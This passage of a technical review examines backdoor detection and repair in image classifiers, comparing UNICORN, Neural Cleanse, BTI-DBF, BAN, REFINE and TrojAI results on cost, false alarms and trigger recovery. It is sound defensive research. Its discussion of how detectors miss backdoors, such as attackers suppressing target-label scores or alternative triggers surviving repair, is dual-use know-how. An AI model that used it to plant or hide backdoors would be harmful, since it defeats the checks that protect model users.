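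The scheduler can also skip some labels. Training on the attacker's poisoned images makes the model associate the ordinary content of many classes with the target label, so that label tends to score fairly high even on clean images. Shen and colleagues keep a label only if it scores in the top quarter of labels on at least 65% of the clean images. This filter requires only one pass over the images and reduced 1,000 ImageNet labels to about 20.

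On a single Quadro RTX 6000, they measured these average times for ImageNet models, half of them with a patch backdoor:

| Method | Time per model |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 221,000 seconds (61 hours) |
| K-arm scheduler | 19,000 seconds (5.3 hours) |
| K-arm scheduler with pre-screening | 224 seconds |

Pre-screening saves computing time but risks missing the target label. In about 10% of the sampled TrojAI models, the target label still did not have the smallest trigger after many rounds. An attacker who knows about the pre-screening can also train the model to keep the target label's score low on clean images.

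Wang and colleagues suggest speeding up UNICORN with the K-arm scheduler, but they report no measurements. The scheduler would need changes first. Its score depends on trigger size, and UNICORN stops shrinking its mask once the mask is below the limit, so a defender would need another measure of progress, such as how quickly the classification loss falls while the constraints hold. Switching between labels also means saving two UNets for each label, or 400 for a 200-class model, whereas Neural Cleanse saves only a mask and a pattern for each label. Shen and colleagues also designed K-arm for small triggers and left filters for later work.

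These obstacles don't rule out the scheduler. Wang and colleagues report that FeatureRE, which also trains a UNet for each label, already uses it. Pre-screening may be easier to adopt because it doesn't involve a trigger search.

### Making each step cheaper

Wang and colleagues also suggest mixed precision, again without measuring its effect. Mixed precision means doing most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which saves memory and is faster on recent GPUs but adds rounding error. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, one brightness level is about 0.004. The standard 16-bit format has steps of at most 0.0005 in this range, small enough to distinguish brightness levels. Bfloat16, a common alternative, has steps of up to 0.004, so it could blur a faint trigger such as BppAttack's. Mixed precision also leaves the number of searches unchanged, so it cannot solve the problem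 of many classes.

The choice of constraints also affects the time per step. The constraint on neuron connections that UNICORN's developers rejected takes 373 seconds to compute. Computing it just once per round would take 41 hours in a ten-label scan with 40 rounds per label, the number used in the BAN experiments. Computing the disentanglement loss as many times would take under two and a half minutes.

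### Methods that do not search each label

BTI-DBF saves time by learning one feature mask and one generator for the whole model. By default, the mask takes 20 rounds and the generator takes 30. UNICORN runs 40 rounds for each label, so a ten-class model takes 400. BTI-DBF still produces a trigger, and the defender finds the suspected target label by checking which label the model gives most often to the generator's images.

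BAN checks for a backdoor without recovering a trigger. It makes small changes to the model's weights that raise its error on clean images, learns a feature mask, and tests whether the resulting mistakes concentrate on one label. Its time rose about 20-fold from CIFAR-10 to the 200 ImageNet classes, compared with 75-fold for BTI-DBF. BAN may slow down less on large images because it has no image-generating network.

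*Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a two-stage method. The first stage, Steps, screens for suspicious classes without going through every label. The second, DMS, is slower and runs only on the samples that the first stage flags. The times are in seconds per sample:

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Steps | DMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.32 | 0.14 | 2.51 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 74.84 | 0.27 | 22.12 |
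| PubFig (faces) | 249.69 | 0.53 | 541.26 |

When the task changed from classifying ten digits to classifying 43 traffic signs, Neural Cleanse became 32 times slower, while Steps became only about twice as slow. On the face images, DMS took more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse, so the method saves time there only if the first stage flags few samples.

The fastest recent method, DFBScanner, takes about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. Yu and colleagues designed it to examine only the weights and biases of the model's final layer, where a backdoor tends to leave unusual values for the target label. It needs no images, and its running time hardly depends on the number of classes. Like BAN, it recovers no trigger, but it does identify the most suspicious label. A defender who wants the trigger could then run UNICORN on that label alone, which would take about two minutes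 for a CIFAR-10 model instead of 20. If DFBScanner misses the backdoor or identifies the wrong label, though, UNICORN would not be run on the right one.

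## Deciding whether a model is backdoored

A full search produces a recovered trigger for every label. Wang and colleagues classify the model as backdoored if the recovered trigger for any label succeeds on more than 90% of test images that the search did not use. Unlike the anomaly index in Neural Cleanse, this rule is applied to each label separately, so a model in which all ten labels exceed 90% also counts as backdoored.

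### The developers' own results

Wang and colleagues measured how well UNICORN recovers triggers in 88 settings, combining eight attacks with eight CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet ones. The recovered triggers succeeded on 95.60% of images on average, while the injected triggers all succeeded on more than 95%.

In five of the 88 settings, the recovered trigger scored below 90%, with a low of 82.29% for BppAttack on a MobileNetV2. The 90% rule would miss these five models unless the trigger for some other label happened to pass. Seven more settings scored between 90% and 92%, so the exact threshold matters. A threshold of 95% would miss 26 of the 88, and a threshold of 80% would miss none. Wang and colleagues do not explain why they chose 90%. They also do not report how high clean models score, which a defender would need to know to tell whether 80% would be better.

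They also compared UNICORN with four older methods on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. Two of these, Neural Cleanse and the K-arm scheduler, appeared earlier. TABOR adds penalties to the Neural Cleanse search to discourage oversized and noisy triggers, and the topological method favours triggers made of few connected pieces. These are the average success rates of the recovered triggers:

| Method | Patch, blend and SIG | Three filters | WaNet | BppAttack |
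|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90.95% | 68.34% | 61.90% | 55.83% |
| K-arm | 89.68% | 67.25% | 62.50% | 59.84% |
| TABOR | 90.61% | 67.24% | 64.86% | 49.01% |
| Topological | 91.18% | 69.35% | 62.06% | 60.18% |
| UNICORN | 99.51% | 96.20% | 99.95% | 99.33% |

UNICORN did better than the older methods in every column, and its lead was by far the largest outside pixel space. The older methods cannot represent a filter or a warp, but their triggers still worked on about half to three-quarters of the images.

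A success rate on a backdoored model says nothing about false alarms, so Wang and colleagues ran a separate detection test, again with ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10. For each of three attacks, they trained 20 clean and 20 backdoored models:

| Method | Clean models flagged | Patch models found | 1977 filter models found | WaNet models found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
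| K-arm | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| TABOR | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Topological | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| UNICORN | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

UNICORN found 57 of the 60 backdoored models, but its false alarm rate is much less certain. Each method flagged the same number of clean models for all three attacks, so Wang and colleagues probably reused one set of 20 clean models. With one false alarm in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.1% to 25%.

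The choice of ResNet18 may also have made detection look easier than it is. In the main experiments, every recovered trigger for a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 succeeded on more than 94% of images. The five settings where the success rate was below 90% all used other architectures.

### Why a high success rate is weak evidence

A clean model can have natural backdoors, and a single faint pattern added to every image, called a universal adversarial perturbation, can also make it misclassify them. UNICORN's search is even less constrained, because P and Q can change each image differently. They may simply learn to produce adversarial examples, which are images altered just enough to make the model misclassify them.

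In the developers' detection test, no label passed 90% in 19 of the 20 clean models, which is some evidence that the disentanglement loss rules out such solutions. But the count does not show how close those models came to 90%. If their best labels reached 30%, the rule has a wide margin, but if they reached 88%, a slightly longer search could have flagged most of them.

The US TrojAI programme directly tested how well an optimised trigger works on clean models. Its evaluators optimised small patches to fool both clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). They placed the patches either on the sign or in a corner of the background, in three sizes, and repeated each attack from five random starts.

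The largest background patches, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, had high success rates on both clean and backdoored models. Black patches and random noise in the same place had no effect, so the high rates came from the optimised content. Small patches on the sign, like the programme's real patch triggers, separated clean from backdoored models better. Almost all the very high success rates were in backdoored models, where the optimisation had often recovered the attacker's trigger. When the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with an injected trigger, success rates on clean and backdoored models were again similar.

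Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are milder than injected backdoors and did not distort the programme's scores. This is reassuring when the defender knows what form the trigger takes, but a defender using UNICORN does not and has to allow for many forms at once.

The 90% rule also assumes that the attacker wants the trigger to work nearly every time. An attacker who can try repeatedly may settle for less. The TrojAI evaluators tested detectors on 12 language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Four detectors had separated clean from backdoored models perfectly when the triggers worked more reliably. On these 12, their performance varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In another language task, most detectors performed only slightly worse. UNICORN does not appear to have been tested this way, and all the backdoors in its main experiments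 had success rates above 95%.

### An independent count of false alarms

Xu and colleagues ran UNICORN on a larger set of models for their BAN experiments, after tightening its bounds because the defaults flagged everything. They used three architectures for CIFAR-10, with 20 clean models and 100 backdoored ones for each:

| Architecture | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models found |
|---|---|---|
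| ResNet18 | 6 of 20 | 85 of 100 |
| VGG16 | 6 of 20 | 84 of 100 |
| DenseNet121 | 8 of 20 | 74 of 100 |
| Total | 20 of 60 (33%) | 243 of 300 (81%) |

Both error rates are much higher in Xu and colleagues' tests than in the UNICORN paper. For ResNet18, UNICORN misclassified 6 of 20 clean models in their tests and 1 of 20 in the UNICORN paper, a difference that chance could explain. The VGG16 and DenseNet121 results make that explanation less likely. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing detector and had to choose UNICORN's bounds themselves, so better settings might have improved its results. But most defenders would also be running UNICORN on models its developers never saw.

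Xu and colleagues summarise each method by the share of all 360 models it classified correctly, which is 78.61% for UNICORN and 60.56% for Neural Cleanse. This measure gives little weight to false alarms, because five-sixths of the models were backdoored. Calling every model backdoored would have scored 83.33%. Averaging the accuracy on clean models and the accuracy on backdoored models gives the two groups equal weight:

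| Method | Clean models flagged, of 60 | Backdoored models found, of 300 | Average of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 158 | 76.3% |
| TABOR | 0 | 153 | 75.5% |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 211 | 76.8% |
| UNICORN | 20 | 243 | 73.8% |
| BTI-DBF, repaired | 9 | 260 | 85.8% |
| BAN | 0 | 290 | 98.3% |

By this measure, UNICORN ranks last, slightly behind Neural Cleanse. It found 85 more backdoored models than Neural Cleanse but also flagged a third of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 60 clean models, but with a sample that small, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

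### What a flag means when few models are backdoored

In both sets of tests, at least half of the models were backdoored. A company checking downloaded models would presumably find far fewer. If p is the share of models that are backdoored, d the share of those that the method finds, and q the share of clean models that it flags, then the share of flagged models that are truly backdoored is

p·d / ( p·d + (1 − p)·q )

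Suppose 5% of models are backdoored, so a batch of 2,000 contains 100 backdoored models and 1,900 clean ones. The 5% is only an example, because nobody knows the real share.

| | Rates from the UNICORN paper (d = 95%, q = 5%) | Rates from BAN's test (d = 81%, q = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models flagged | 95 | 81 |
| Clean models flagged | 95 | 633 |
| Share of flagged models that are backdoored | 50% | 11% |
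| Share of unflagged models that are backdoored | 0.3% | 1.5% |

In BAN's test, 243 of the 263 models that UNICORN flagged were backdoored, or 92%. With the same error rates but a much smaller share of backdoored models, about eight of every nine flagged models would be clean. Even on the figures from UNICORN's developers, a flagged model in that second mix would be no more likely to be backdoored than clean.

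The 50% figure is very uncertain because it depends on a false-alarm rate estimated from one false alarm in 20 clean models. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about 98% of flagged models would be backdoored, and if it were 25%, about 17% would be.

A pass on UNICORN's test is more informative when backdoors are rare. If 5% of models are backdoored, a pass lowers the chance that a model is backdoored to 0.3% on the developers' figures, or to 1.5% on BAN's. UNICORN may therefore be more useful for choosing which models to examine further than for deciding which to reject.

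### More labels, more false alarms

The rule flags a model if any one of its labels passes 90%, so every additional label is another chance of a false alarm. If each label of a clean model passes with probability r, independently of the others, then a clean model with K labels is flagged with probability

1 − (1 − r)^K

A false-alarm rate of 5% with ten labels corresponds to r = 0.51%, or about one label in 195. At the same r, the rule would flag 20% of clean models with 43 labels (as in the German traffic-sign set), 64% with 200 labels and 99% with 1,000. To keep the rate at 5% with 200 labels, r would have to be about one label in 3,900. If BAN's false-alarm rate of 33% is right for ten labels, nearly every clean model with 200 labels would be flagged.

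Labels are not independent, because some clean models are easier to fool than others, and a search that succeeds for one of their labels is more likely to succeed for the rest. This clusters the false alarms in fewer models. In the extreme case, where the search succeeds for all of a model's labels or for none, the number of labels doesn't affect how often clean models are flagged. The value of r may also change with the number of classes. In a 200-class model, a trigger has to move images from 199 other classes into one, which could be harder than moving them from the nine others in a 10-class model.

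The 64% figure is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. No published test has measured UNICORN's false-alarm rate on models with many classes. Xu and colleagues tested the original BTI-DBF on such models, and it flagged three of ten clean models with 200 ImageNet classes but none of 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. BTI-DBF does not search each label, so its false alarms must have another cause, perhaps the larger images or the harder task. For either method, a low false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to bigger models.

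### How trigger inversion fared in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI programme provides the largest test of trigger inversion on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran it in rounds. For each round, the organisers released clean and backdoored models for practice and kept two more sets hidden on a government server. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and see its score on the first hidden set. The organisers used the second to check whether teams had gradually tuned their detectors to the first.

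At first, the programme ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Many detectors separated the models reasonably well but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and teams learned to clip their scores to avoid the penalty. The organisers then switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Reese and colleagues list these ROC-AUC results for trigger inversion in the image-classification rounds:

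| Round | Purdue | SRI International | Indiana University |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

These rounds began before Wang and colleagues published UNICORN. The report gives only the 95.60% from the original UNICORN paper, so it has no TrojAI result for UNICORN to compare with BAN's.

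Reese and colleagues called trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, based on an AUC of about 0.9. A detector with that AUC still makes many errors. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.91 finds only about 60% of backdoored models when it flags 5% of clean ones. If 5% of models are backdoored, about 39% of its flags are correct. ROC-AUC also doesn't show where to set the threshold, which someone with a single suspect model has to decide.

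In each round, the hidden models came from the same process as the practice models. Detectors often performed worse on models from a different process. The evaluators took detectors from three image rounds and ran each one on the models from the other two. Several that did well in their own round did poorly on the others, although one group's later submissions generalized better. Some of these detectors used approaches other than trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues also report that detectors tended to work well across different architectures and datasets, but were extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of epochs.

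The evaluators counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged in their best submissions. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds, and at most 3% in the other three. In some rounds, these models had more often undergone strong adversarial training, in which developers train a model on images altered to make it misclassify them. However, the Purdue team found that natural triggers were common in models without adversarial training. Both findings suggest that the false-alarm rate depends on how a model was trained, but neither establishes a cause.

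### A procedure for reaching a verdict

A defender can replace the fixed 90% threshold with one measured on clean models:

1. **Collect clean models.** They should have the same architecture and number of classes as the suspect model, and as far as possible the same training recipe. If the recipe is unknown, the set should include models with and without adversarial training.
2. **Divide the clean images.** The search uses one part and the success rates come from the other. Images that already belong to the label under test should be left out of both.
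3. **Scan every clean model in full.** Use the same bounds, number of steps and images as for the suspect model. Repeat each label from three or five random starts and take the median success rate. Then record the highest median among the model's labels.
4. **Set the threshold at the highest value recorded for any clean model.** Flag the suspect model if its own highest median is above this.
5. **Plant backdoors in copies of the clean models and scan those too.** They should include several kinds of trigger, because a method can find every patch and miss every warp.
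6. **Report both error rates as counts**, along with the settings and the number of random starts.

Comparing models by their highest label score accounts for testing many labels without assuming that the labels are independent. If the suspect model is clean and comes from the same population as n clean calibration models, the chance that its score exceeds all of theirs is at most 1 in n + 1. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 5% with 19 calibration models and 1% with 99, however many labels the models have.

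The median matters because individual runs vary. In the TrojAI patch tests, small background patches typically had a median success rate below 20%, but single attempts on some models did much better. Keeping the best of five runs gives every label five chances to pass by luck. If the runs were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per scan would become 23%. Wang and colleagues give only one success rate per setting, so it is unclear how much UNICORN's results vary between runs.

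The number of test images also matters. A trigger that works on 86% of images would still score above 90% about 9% of the time when tested on 100 images, but almost never when tested on 1,000. Ten images per class are enough for the search but not for measuring the success rate accurately, particularly if the defender has to split them between the two.

The main obstacle is getting the clean models. Someone with only ten images per class cannot train them, and would have to find trustworthy public models or train on a similar public dataset. Computing time is the other constraint. At 20 minutes per scan, 19 CIFAR-10 models take just over six hours on one GPU, or 19 hours with three random starts. The same number of 200-class models takes more than five days with a single start, even with small images.

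With fewer clean models, the defender can still calibrate but should state the uncertainty. If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 clean models, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 14%. Some late rounds of the TrojAI programme provided just one clean and one backdoored model for practice, to mimic this shortage.

The threshold can also depend on more than success rate. SRI's detector fed the shape, colour and connectedness of the recovered triggers, along with their success rates, into a small neural network, which learned to tell real triggers from accidental ones. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models, so this option suits organisations that examine many models.

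A flagged model needs a second test to check whether the recovered trigger is natural, and the Purdue team designed Ex-Ray for this. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, so that swapping their activations between images of the two classes also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that distinguish images of the first class from the same images with the recovered trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger only imitates the ordinary features of the target class, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%.

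A different kind of detector can also serve as the second test. If half of the flagged models are backdoored, and a second detector finds 95% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones, then 95% of the models that both detectors flag are backdoored. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but most TrojAI teams' detectors wrongly flagged some of the same clean models, which suggests that detectors often make the same mistakes. In the two TrojAI rounds that the evaluators examined, combinations of detectors from several teams still had lower cross-entropy than combinations from any single team.

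## Comparing the recovered trigger with the real one and using it for repair

A recovered trigger that is good enough to detect a backdoor may not be good enough to remove it. If the recovered trigger differs from the real one, a model trained to ignore the recovered trigger may still respond to the real one.

### Success, appearance and internal effect

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves have the injected trigger, so they can stamp the same test images with both triggers and compare the results. A defender with a suspect model can make only some of these comparisons:

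| Question | With the injected trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the recovered trigger work? | Compare the two attack success rates | Measure the recovered trigger's success rate on unused images |
| Does it look like the injected trigger? | Compare the two stamped versions by eye, SSIM or pixel distance | No direct check, since SSIM to the original shows only how visible the change is |
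| Does it act on the same features? | Compare the two sets of intermediate features, by distance or angle | No direct check, but see whether the features move the same way on every image and from every random start |

A recovered trigger can also be tested on a clean model of the same architecture. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) reports that clean models given injected triggers chose the target label about as often as chance. A recovered trigger that also fools a clean model is therefore probably a general adversarial pattern. A trigger that fails on the clean model may still be an adversarial pattern, because such patterns can be specific to one model.

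### Feature distances

In the BTI-DBF experiments, Xu and colleagues measured the distance between the features of the two stamped versions. These are their results for CIFAR-10, where lower is better. LC is an attack that adds a patch only to images already in the target class.

| Injected trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 8.20 | 18.34 | 7.81 |
| Blend | 6.49 | 2.19 | 1.79 |
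| WaNet | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| IAD | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| LC patch | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| BppAttack | 11.75 | 12.38 | 6.38 |

Across three datasets, BTI-DBF recovered triggers closer to the real ones than UNICORN did in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was IAD on ImageNet, where BTI-DBF's distance was 0.29 and UNICORN's was 0.27. UNICORN's largest distance was 144.18, for a patch on traffic signs, compared with 8.03 for BTI-DBF. On CIFAR-10, UNICORN's result was also further from the real warp than Neural Cleanse's, even though Neural Cleanse cannot represent a warp.

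UNICORN's developers had found cosine similarities of up to 0.88 in their own tests. The two results are compatible, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on vector length. If a recovered trigger pushes the features in the right direction but twice as far, the cosine can be near 1 while the distance is large. A search that keeps raising the target label's probability could easily overshoot this way.

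The distances are not comparable between rows, because the size of the features and how far the injected trigger moves them both vary from model to model. BadNets and LC use the same kind of patch, yet BTI-DBF's distances for them are 7.81 and 0.09.

This variation may also explain why some methods had small distances for WaNet and IAD but usually identified the wrong target label, a result that Xu and colleagues noted and left for later work. If the injected trigger barely moves the features, a search that recovers nothing will still produce a small distance. The comparison lacks a baseline, which would be the distance between the unstamped images and the images with the injected trigger. Dividing by it would give a clearer score, with 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a result no better than leaving the images alone.

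Distance also weights every feature equally, while the label may depend on only a few. Suppose a model has three features and gives the target label when the last one exceeds 5. The injected trigger changes an image's features from (3, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 6). A recovered trigger that changes them to (3, 2, 4.5) is 1.5 away from the injected trigger's result but doesn't produce the target label, while one that changes them to (6, 6, 6) is 5 away and does.

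A difference in appearance is easier to defend when the goal is detection. A backdoored model responds to many triggers near the injected one, so UNICORN can find the backdoor by recovering a different one. Xu and colleagues accept that backdoors generalise like this, which is why they compare features instead of pixels. The same generalisation is a problem for repair, because removing one trigger may leave the others.

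### Alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues argue that a backdoor is a region of feature space, and that the attacker's trigger is only one way to reach it. A ResNet18 compresses the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into 512 features, so many changes to the image can produce the same shift in features. They call any other change that reaches the region an alternative trigger.

To look for such triggers, they averaged the features of clean images and, separately, of the same images with the injected trigger. The backdoor direction d is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1. To check d, they moved the features of 100 images along it without changing the pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the shift the injected trigger causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift.

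The search then changes each image x into x′ by maximising

−ℒ( f(x′), yₜ ) + β·⟨h(x′), d⟩

while no colour value may change by more than a set limit. The first term rewards the target label, and the second rewards features that extend along d. A defender could not run this search, because computing d requires the injected trigger.

Abad and colleagues ran it on backdoored CIFAR-10 models before and after two repairs. One is the repair method from BAN, which fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons. The other is NAD, which fine-tunes it to imitate a clean model's inner activity. The table gives success rates on a ResNet18, with about 10% expected by chance:

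| Attack | Injected, no repair | Alternative, no repair | Injected, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Injected, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.30% | 99.78% | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blend | 83.98% | 99.53% | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 60.29% | 100.0% | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| IAD | 88.32% | 92.36% | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

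Both repairs nearly disabled the injected triggers, yet the alternative ones still worked on most images. (The paper gives two default limits on the pixel change, 8 and 32 brightness levels, so the results before and after repair may not be strictly comparable.)

They also tested the best case for trigger inversion, in which the defender knows the exact injected trigger and retrains the model on correctly labeled images stamped with it. Afterward, the injected trigger succeeded at close to chance rates, except for IAD, but alternative triggers often still worked. Retraining on the alternative triggers instead did little to stop them. On the ResNet18, they still succeeded on 96% to 99% of images for BadNets, Blend and WaNet, but on only 18% for IAD.

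These experiments lack an important control. Abad and colleagues tried the injected triggers on clean models, but they don't report searching those models for alternative triggers. Clean models are also vulnerable to small adversarial changes, so some of these successes may be unrelated to the backdoor. An ordinary adversarial attack without the feature term reached 97% to 99% success on the same three kinds of backdoored model, with changes of at most 8 levels.

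The feature term may not settle this, although it was meant to do so by tying the search to the backdoor. Moving along d mainly raises the target label's score, so any image pushed towards that label will probably move along d too. Abad and colleagues found similar alignment with d for the ordinary attack and took this to mean that both searches reach the backdoor region. It could equally mean that d is partly the direction of the target class.

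The alternative triggers also differ from anything UNICORN would return. Each is computed for a single image, and their average SSIM on CIFAR-10 is about 0.25 or lower, well below UNICORN's minimum of 0.85. An attacker would need the model, or a close copy, to make them. Abad and colleagues leave the search for one alternative trigger that works on many images to future work.

A low success rate for the injected trigger after repair cannot show that the backdoor is gone, and a low rate for the recovered trigger is even weaker evidence. A defender should rerun the trigger search on the repaired model and compare the result with the same search on a clean model.

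### Retraining on stamped images

Wang and colleagues name repair as one use for recovered triggers. The usual method is to stamp clean images with the trigger, give them their correct labels and continue training. In BTI-DBF's version, with generator G as the recovered trigger, the model's weights change to minimise

ℒ( f(x), y ) + ℒ( f(G(x)), y ) + ‖h(x) − h(G(x))‖

The first term preserves accuracy on clean images, the second trains the model to label stamped images correctly, and the third makes the features of each image's clean and stamped versions more similar. After 20 rounds of retraining, BTI-DBF searches the retrained model for a trigger again, and it repeats this cycle five times.

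Repeating the cycle makes the repair much more effective. After one cycle, the injected trigger still worked on 21.54% of images for BadNets, 31.79% for the blend and 42.31% for BppAttack. After five cycles, the rates were 1.36%, 7.92% and 5.02%. The single-cycle results show that unlearning one recovered trigger can leave a backdoor behind. They are stronger evidence of this than the alternative-trigger experiments because the attacker's own trigger kept working.

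Repair also depends on how well the search recovers the trigger. When Xu and colleagues left out the step that separates benign features from the rest, BppAttack still succeeded on 84.44% of images after retraining. With the full method, retraining cut the success rate of every injected trigger to below 10% on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a 100-class ImageNet subset, and accuracy fell by less than five percentage points.

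None of these tests retrained a model on images stamped by UNICORN. The nearest substitute is FeatureRE's repair method, which Xu and colleagues included. On CIFAR-10, it cut the warp attack's success rate to 0.02%, but left the BadNets patch at 35.42% and BppAttack at 100%.

### Cleaning the input instead of the model

A defender who cannot change the model can put another network in front of it. This network, C, learns to undo the recovered trigger. BTI-DBF trains it on stamped images with

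ℒ( f(C(G(x))), y ) + ‖h(x) − h(C(G(x)))‖ + ‖x − C(G(x))‖

so that the cleaned image gets the correct label and resembles the original in both features and pixels. It adds the same three terms with x in place of G(x), because C will also receive pictures that carry no trigger. Without these extra terms, C distorts ordinary pictures and accuracy drops sharply.

Xu and colleagues report similar results for the two uses on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then the injected trigger's success rate:

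| Attack | No defence | Retraining | Input cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.82% / 99.88% | 92.00% / 1.36% | 90.28% / 1.23% |
| Blend | 93.08% / 97.31% | 91.60% / 7.92% | 89.13% / 1.00% |
| WaNet | 94.53% / 99.59% | 90.82% / 0.94% | 89.14% / 1.60% |
| IAD | 94.07% / 99.41% | 91.91% / 1.22% | 90.21% / 3.73% |
| BppAttack | 93.88% / 99.99% | 90.98% / 5.02% | 89.39% / 2.52% |

Cleaning reduces accuracy slightly more, but it can also detect an attack in progress. If an image's label changes when C cleans it, the image probably carried a trigger. For BadNets, this test caught 99% of triggered images, and 93% of the images it flagged had a trigger.

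### REFINE's objection

The quality of the recovered trigger limits how well input cleaning can work, and *REFINE* argues that this quality is often too low. In its examples, the cleaning network removes a BadNets patch, which BTI-DBF recovers well, but leaves much of a blended picture, which BTI-DBF recovers badly. A search may also find a "pseudo-trigger", a natural weakness of the model. A cleaning network trained on a pseudo-trigger can damage the ordinary content of an input image and leave the real trigger in place.

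The same experiments include the only test in these papers of using UNICORN's learned transformation for repair. The researchers used the generator that UNICORN recovered to train a cleaning network by BTI-DBF's method. The first three columns below give accuracy and the injected trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10, and the last two give only the success rate on 50 ImageNet classes. The BATT attack uses rotation as its trigger.

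| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, UNICORN | CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF | ImageNet, UNICORN | ImageNet, BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.24% / 100% | 86.08% / 22.96% | 89.14% / 5.60% | 88.90% | 6.17% |
| Blend | 91.04% / 100% | 84.09% / 53.46% | 87.44% / 61.52% | 98.00% | 97.67% |
| WaNet | 91.15% / 99.97% | 85.59% / 6.67% | 88.64% / 4.37% | 94.86% | 92.17% |
| BATT | 92.48% / 100% | 74.99% / 0.87% | 89.89% / 4.80% | 41.86% | 6.94% |

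UNICORN's transformation was accurate enough to clean a warp from small pictures, but not from large ones. It also stopped the rotation trigger on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell by more than 17 points. UNICORN's recovered triggers for blends had worked on nearly every image in its developers' tests, yet a cleaning network trained on one left the injected blend working more than half the time. A high success rate therefore doesn't reliably show that a recovered trigger is accurate enough for cleaning.

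The objection holds for blends in the REFINE experiments, but BTI-DBF's cleaning worked against the patch and the rotation on both datasets. Xu and colleagues, who developed BTI-DBF, also reported a success rate of only 1.00% for blends after cleaning, compared with 61.52% in the REFINE experiments. Both used a blend strength of 0.1, but Xu and colleagues blended in random noise, while the REFINE experiments used a Hello Kitty picture. The outcome may depend on which picture the attacker chooses, and the defender cannot know that in advance.

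REFINE defends a model without recovering the trigger. It trains a UNet to redraw every image so heavily that a trigger is unlikely to survive, and then shuffles the model's labels. For example, the UNet may learn to turn planes into pictures that the model classifies as frogs, and a fixed table then translates "frog" back to "plane". Because of the shuffle, the UNet doesn't have to preserve the features the model normally uses. In one test, the BadNets attack succeeded 0.68% of the time with the shuffle and 70.76% without it.

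In the main comparison, REFINE kept the success rate of every attack below 3% on both datasets. It needs no labels, but it needs many images. Its accuracy fell from 91.20% when trained on all of CIFAR-10 to 83.93% when trained on a fifth of it. BTI-DBF used a twentieth of the training set, with labels. Training took about 37 minutes for REFINE and 15 for BTI-DBF's cleaning network.

### Reconstructing what the trigger does

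Retraining does not strictly need a picture of the trigger, only its effect on the features that decide the label. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate that effect directly. For each label k, they find the smallest shift s that, when added to the last-layer features of every clean image, makes the model choose k:

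minimise ½‖s‖²  subject to  (w_k − w_j)·(h(xᵢ) + s) ≥ 0  for every image i and every label j ≠ k

Here h gives the features just before the final layer, and w_j holds that layer's weights for label j. For each rival label, only the image hardest to move matters. With 2,500 images and ten labels, this cuts 22,500 conditions to nine. The problem is also convex, so it has a single best solution and the search cannot get stuck at a worse one, as a search that trains two UNets can.

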